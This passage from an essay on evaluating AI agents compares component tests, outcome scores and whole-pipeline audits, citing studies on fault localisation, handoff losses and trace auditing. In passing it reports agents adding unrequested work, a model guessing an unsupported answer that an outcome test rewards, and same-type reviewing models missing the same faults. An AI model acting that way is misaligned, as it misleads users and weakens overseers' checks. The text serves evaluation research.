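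*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also gives an example of two agents that are each safe on every input alone but unsafe together. But its results offer little hope of proving safety by testing the group as a whole, because a group of agents is mathematically just a bigger agent, and the difficulties of verifying one agent apply to it too. In a bounded case where N steps are enough to determine whether one agent is safe, checking n agents together can take up to Nⁿ steps. If N were 1,000, the limit for three agents would be a billion steps.

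In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that evidence about the parts of a system also applies to the whole. They distinguish the claim a tester wants to make, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. A component test can still produce sound evidence, but the argument from that evidence to a claim about the whole system becomes weak.

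In the refund case, a component test fully supports the claim that the payment tool rejects calls without an approval number, but not the claim that the shop pays only when it has proof of damage. Richard and colleagues think testers can still defend narrow claims like the first, but that the documented methods don't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave.

### The case for testing components

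*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of coding agents have too few tests of single components. Most coding benchmarks run an agent on a whole programming task and report one score. A run can take hours, and if it fails, the developers don't know whether to change the model, the instructions, the tools or the automatic checks. They can replace one component at a time and run everything again, but with ten components that means ten more sets of long runs.

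In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 58.0% and 79.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, depending on the harness around it. An agent carries out these tasks by typing commands. Someone who saw only the lowest score might replace the model when the harness was the problem.

Researchers at Tessl, a vendor of tools for coding agents, recommend testing each component while holding the rest constant. For example, a team can plant bugs in a program to see whether its automatic tests catch them. The researchers agree that whole-task scores reflect real use and want both kinds of test, as in ordinary software engineering. Some object that component tests cost too much. The researchers argue that acting on a misleading score costs more, but they don't measure either cost.

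Their strongest complaint, that you can't tell from a failure what to fix, applies to outcome scores. It applies much less to audits, because an auditor reads the trace to find the faulty step, though models and people both often disagree about which step that is. The complaint about cost applies fully to audits, because an auditor needs a complete run and then has to read it.

An outcome score can also make a component look faulty when it never ran. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined agents on long computer-security tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing information from earlier in the task. In most of the failures, it had not yet reached a point where it had information to reuse. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs reach the last stage and 15 of those succeed. The overall success rate is 15%, but the last stage works 75% of the time when it runs. To improve this pipeline,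 the developers should start with the earlier stages.

### What five good handoffs add up to

Suppose that a task has five handoffs, and that component tests show each one preserving a required condition 97% of the time. If the losses are independent, the condition survives the whole task with probability

P = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

So the pipeline loses the condition in about one run in seven, even though each handoff looks reliable. For P to reach 95%, each handoff would have to preserve the condition about 99% of the time.

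Real losses are rarely independent, because the same hard case or the same model can cause several of them. The table shows how much this dependence matters.

| Assumption about the five handoffs | Condition survives |
|---|---|
| Losses are independent | 86% |
| All the losses fall on the same 3% of tasks | 97% |
| No task would cause a loss at more than one handoff | 85% |
| A tenth of tasks are hard, with 79% preserved at each handoff; for the rest it is 99% | 89% |
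| Each note is harder to use than the last, so the rate falls from 97% to 95%, 93%, 91% and 89% | 69% |

In the first four rows, every handoff averages 97%, so the component tests would give identical results. With that average, the survival rate has to be between 85% and 97%. The fourth row's survival rate is higher than it would be if failures were independent, but only 31% of the hard tasks keep the condition to the end. If the hard tasks are, for example, complaints in a second language, one group of customers gets most of the failures.

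The last row falls below the 85% floor because the 97% came from tests with clean inputs. In the pipeline, later components work from notes that earlier ones have damaged. An auditor can check for this by comparing the survival rate in whole runs with the product of the component scores. If the whole-run rate is much lower, some of the failures probably come from what the components pass to one another.

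*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examined three business workflows and found that 63% of the failing steps followed from an earlier failure. That figure relies on a simple rule, which traces a failing step back to the worst-scoring failed step that fed into it. If the figure is about right, a hundred failing steps contain 37 separate faults to repair.

Later interceptions raise the success rate again. If a check catches a share c of the losses, the share of runs that end well is

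R = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − c)

In Ma and colleagues' discount workflow, later steps caught 60 of 96 errors, so c was 0.625. With P at 0.86, R would be about 95%, so a company could have an outcome score of about 95% while losing the condition in 14% of its runs.

A check only helps, though, if it can detect the loss. In the refund case, the manager reads only the summary, so c is close to zero for a photo the summary doesn't mention. A reviewing model of the same type as the one that wrote the note may overlook the same things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to consider failures that spread through shared suppliers and components, and tells companies to test how agents interact even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

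By the same arithmetic, the best argument for component tests is that they need fewer runs to detect a change at a single handoff. If a model update raises the rate at which one of the five handoffs loses the condition from 3% to 10%, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level needs about 190 tests of that handoff for each version. Testing whole runs by whether the condition survives takes about 580 runs of each version, because the other four handoffs add losses of their own. If a later check catches 62.5% of the losses and the tester looks only at outcomes, it takes about 1,750 runs of each version.

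An auditor who inspected that handoff in every run of the whole pipeline would need only about 200 runs of each version, because most runs would show it directly. Each run would still cost far more than a component test.

### Judging steps alone and in context

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of finding faults in the same workflow runs. The workflows handled customer service, data analysis and documents. They used the same tools and instructions as the company's live systems, but worked on old queries with personal details removed. Human experts rated 987 steps from 150 runs and judged 195 steps to be failures. The researchers then counted how many of these each method flagged.

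| Method | Failing steps found | False alarm rate | Correct root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judges only the final output | 41% | 8% | Not applicable |
| 47 hand-written rules | 58% | 5% | 45% |
| A model judges each step separately | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| A model judges each step together with the earlier steps it depended on | 89% | 7% | 72% |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because the judge and scoring guide were the same in both. Linking the steps helped the judge catch more failures and raise fewer false alarms. The advantage was 15 percentage points in runs of up to three steps and 28 points in runs of at least six. Human experts agreed with one another on the root cause 81% of the time, so 72% is not far from the practical limit.

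The 41% is less informative because a judge that reads only the final output can't detect an early failure that left the output intact, so it was bound to do badly on a count of failing steps. The third row also isn't quite a component test, since the judge evaluated steps from real runs, with whatever inputs they received. A tester who chose the inputs might have found more faults or fewer.

Three teams with 18 engineers then used the system for four months while developing their agents. It traced 23% of the customer-service agent's failures to a step that cut off part of the company's policy before the agent read it. Repairing that step lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points. Testing the agent with the full policy would have missed the fault.

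The system also raised 23 alarms about new versions getting worse. The teams considered 8 genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. The time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the first figure comes from engineers' memories and the second from computer logs. All three workflows came from one organisation, and most followed a fairly fixed sequence. The advantage would probably shrink for agents that loop a lot or hand work to one another in parallel.

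### One trace, read in pieces and as a whole

A similar question is whether a judge should read a trace in one go or examine its spans one by one. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) built a system that scores every model call and tool call separately and also scores the agent's behaviour across the whole run.

One example used to illustrate the need for both component tests and whole-pipeline audits is an agent that had to find two airflow measurements in a YouTube video and invented them. Human annotators marked four problems in the agent's trace.

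| Problem | Span by span | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| The searches returned nothing relevant | Missed | Found |
| The agent kept repeating calls that failed | Missed | Found |
| A tool call had badly formed arguments | Found | Missed |
| The agent invented the answer | Found | Found |

Each repeated call can look reasonable on its own, so the judge has to see several together to recognise the waste. The malformed arguments are only a few characters in one call and are easy to miss in a long text. The researchers chose this single trace to make their point, so it shows how each view can fail but not how often.

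Their larger test used the human-labelled traces in TRAIL. On web-research tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.823 for locating errors when it worked inside their system and 0.292 when it read each trace in one go. On the longer programming traces, the scores were 0.860 and 0.070.

These scores are the share of flagged spans that match a span marked by the annotators, so errors that the judge missed don't lower them. A judge that flagged ten spans in a trace with fifty faulty ones would score 0.8 if eight of the ten were right. About 29% of spans across TRAIL contain an error, so flagging every span would score about 0.29, almost the same as the single reading on the web tasks. The large gap between the methods is therefore a difference in how far a developer can trust a flag.

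There are other reasons for caution. The system describes problems in its own terms, so a language model translated its findings into TRAIL's categories before scoring, while the single-reading judges used those categories directly. The translation matters most for scores that depend on naming the type of error, where the gap was much smaller on the web tasks (0.547 against 0.434). The single reading also left out 6% of the web traces and 23% of the programming traces because they were too long. The annotators' labels were sometimes inconsistent, attributing the same malformed call to the tool in two steps and to the model in the next two. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software.

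Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, got good results by shortening each trace before a model reads it once. Their program, built at Huawei, removes repeated text and trims long outputs, but it keeps every step in order and preserves more of the text around warnings and errors. They compared it with AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues that calls a model several times for each run.

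With GPT-5-mini as the judge for both methods, the single reading located 83% of the labelled failures on Magentic-One runs to within three steps, compared with 45% for AgentRx. On retail runs, the figures were 82% and 59%. The whole test cost $0.42 and took about half an hour with the single reading, compared with $2.46 and four and a half hours with AgentRx.

This measure has the opposite weakness to Madvil and colleagues'. It counts how many labelled failures the judge came close to, but doesn't penalise extra guesses. In the example that Phan and colleagues print, their judge names three steps and AgentRx names one. They also ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration, and all the runs had failed, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on good runs. It suggests that a single reading can work if somebody has first removed irrelevant material from the trace.

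However, shortening could hide a fault like the one in the refund case, because the program would give the payment tool's correct rejection priority over the image tool's report. The program would probably keep the report because it is short, but it might cut a condition in the middle of a long policy document. When Phan and colleagues used only their rules for spotting warnings and errors, without a model, they detected just 31% of the failed retail runs.

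### Changes that a pass rate hides

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole runs with and without one component. The component was a "skill", a short document of instructions that a developer attaches to an agent for a particular kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 49 programming tasks twice, once with a matching skill and once without.

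The average pass rate rose by 0.3 percentage points. It rose on three tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on 45, so by that measure the skills had almost no effect. The researchers' program then lined up each pair of traces, found 696 places where they differed, and used fixed rules to label 522 effects.

| Effect | Kind | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies steps the agent would have left out | Helpful | 0.22 |
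| Prompts the agent to handle an unusual case | Helpful | 3.80 |
| Makes the agent do extra work with the same result | Neutral | 0.86 |
| Leads the agent to copy text that doesn't fit the project | Harmful | 3.76 |
| Leads the agent to add things nobody asked for | Harmful | 2.02 |

Four fifths of the effects occurred in the 37 tasks where the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill, which left the pass rate little room to rise. Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out. On one task, the pass rate rose by 18 points although 13 of the 16 labelled effects were of harmful kinds. Agents also used 1.9 times as much text with the skills on average, and 22 times as much on one task, a drawback that the pass rate doesn't measure.

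The figure of 522 should be discounted heavily because the study ran each task only once per condition. Two runs without any skill would also differ from each other, and the study has no such pairs to measure this difference. A placebo comparison, like the one in ReplayRCA, would have helped. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and some of the copying that the rules classed as harmful was correct.

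The rules also missed the one case where a skill clearly lowered the pass rate, by 20 points. That skill ended with an instruction to save and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, it had gone on to test its work. None of the five labels applied to this failure. An automated audit whose rules cover only what the agent did can therefore miss an omission that a simple outcome test catches.

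### Testing in layers

Several writers recommend using every level of testing and deciding which faults to look for at each. *AI Assurance* proposes five layers.

| Layer | What the tester examines | A test for the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary code and data formats, without calling a model | The payment tool rejects a call that has no approval number |
| 1 | One model component at a time | The summary lists every unmet condition |
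| 2 | One agent's path through a task | The agent gets approval before it tries to pay |
| 3 | Handoffs and coordination | The image tool's report reaches whoever decides |
| 4 | The result for the customer and the business | No refund goes out without proof |

Tests closer to layer 4 are more expensive, and failures there are harder to trace to a cause. The paper therefore advises catching each fault at the lowest layer possible. It also warns that good scores at lower layers don't predict whether the system will achieve the user's goal, since an agent may misunderstand the task at the start and then do every step well.

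For handoffs, the paper suggests running the receiving agent twice, once with a complete brief and once with one element removed. If the two outputs are the same, the test can't distinguish a lost condition from poor reasoning by the receiver. The shop could run this test by removing "no photo attached" from the brief. The scheme is sensible, but the paper supports it with argument and examples and doesn't measure whether companies that use it find more faults.

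The shop can write the layer 1 test only after an audit has shown that the manager relies on the summary. It can then easily run the test hundreds of times whenever the model changes. Mirto and colleagues make one of the strongest arguments for examining whole runs, but they also regard component tests as necessary.

Gorinova and colleagues sort checks by how long they take to give results. Automatic tests take seconds or minutes, reviews take minutes or hours, and customer complaints and incident reports take days or weeks. They suggest using the slow checks to decide which fast ones to trust. If refunds without proof keep appearing in the shop's accounts while the summary test passes, both the test and the pipeline need fixing.

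An outcome test can also pass when the model has guessed the answer. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a customer asks whether a business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved document doesn't mention it, but the model answers yes. If the plan happens to include it, the outcome test passes. A component test of the model with that document would reveal the guess. The paper recommends using whole-system scores to judge overall quality and component scores to decide where to improve.

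### What each method finds

The table collects the evidence from this comparison and the earlier experiments. "Measured" means a study tested the point on at least one system, and "argued" means the point rests on reasoning.

| | Component tests | Outcome scores | Whole-pipeline audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local errors | Find those that the tester thought of (argued) | Found 41% of failing steps (measured) | Found 89% of failing steps (measured) |
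| Lost conditions | Find them if the test names the condition (measured) | Miss them if a later step compensates (measured) | Find them if the record has both sides of each handoff (measured on planted faults) |
| Omissions | Find them if the test requires the missing act (argued) | Find them if the final state is wrong, but don't locate them (measured) | Find them by comparing the record with the policy (argued) |
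| Intercepted errors | Show how many planted errors one check catches (measured) | Miss them (argued) | Can count them: 60 of 96 in one workflow (measured) |
| Good practice | Show what a component can do, not what it does in use (argued) | Miss it (argued) | Can label helpful effects (measured, but nobody checked the labels) |
| Cost | Often one model call (argued) | A complete run, sometimes hours (argued) | A complete run, plus about 2 cents for a small model or 27 minutes for an expert to read it (measured) |
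| Repeatability | Easy to repeat on the same input (argued) | Slow to repeat, and 39 of 54 successful runs failed at least once in three repeats (measured) | Results vary with the run and the reader; of the steps any expert blamed, 56% had only one of three experts behind them (measured) |

The 41% and 89% come from the same test by Guo and colleagues, so they are comparable, subject to the bias against outcome scores. The other measured cells come from different systems and tasks. For instance, the evidence on lost conditions combines Sun and colleagues' handoff experiments with Shah and Kathrotia's planted faults, and neither group tested all three methods. The weakest cell for audits is the one on omissions. Its reasoning is sound, but it depends on somebody first writing down the required acts, and Zhou and colleagues' program failed at that step.

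No study appears to have compared the three methods on a live pipeline at equal cost. Guo and colleagues came closest, but they replayed old queries, and their step-by-step methods used more model calls than the judge that read only the final output. Their four-month pilot involved working teams, but no comparison team spent the same time and money on component tests.

A fair trial would give each method the same budget, including staff time, and test each on real tasks from the same weeks. Separate reviewers would count the distinct faults and the false alarms without knowing which method had reported them. The researchers would also have to plant faults in a copy of the pipeline, where the faults could do no harm, because otherwise nobody could count those that all three methods missed.
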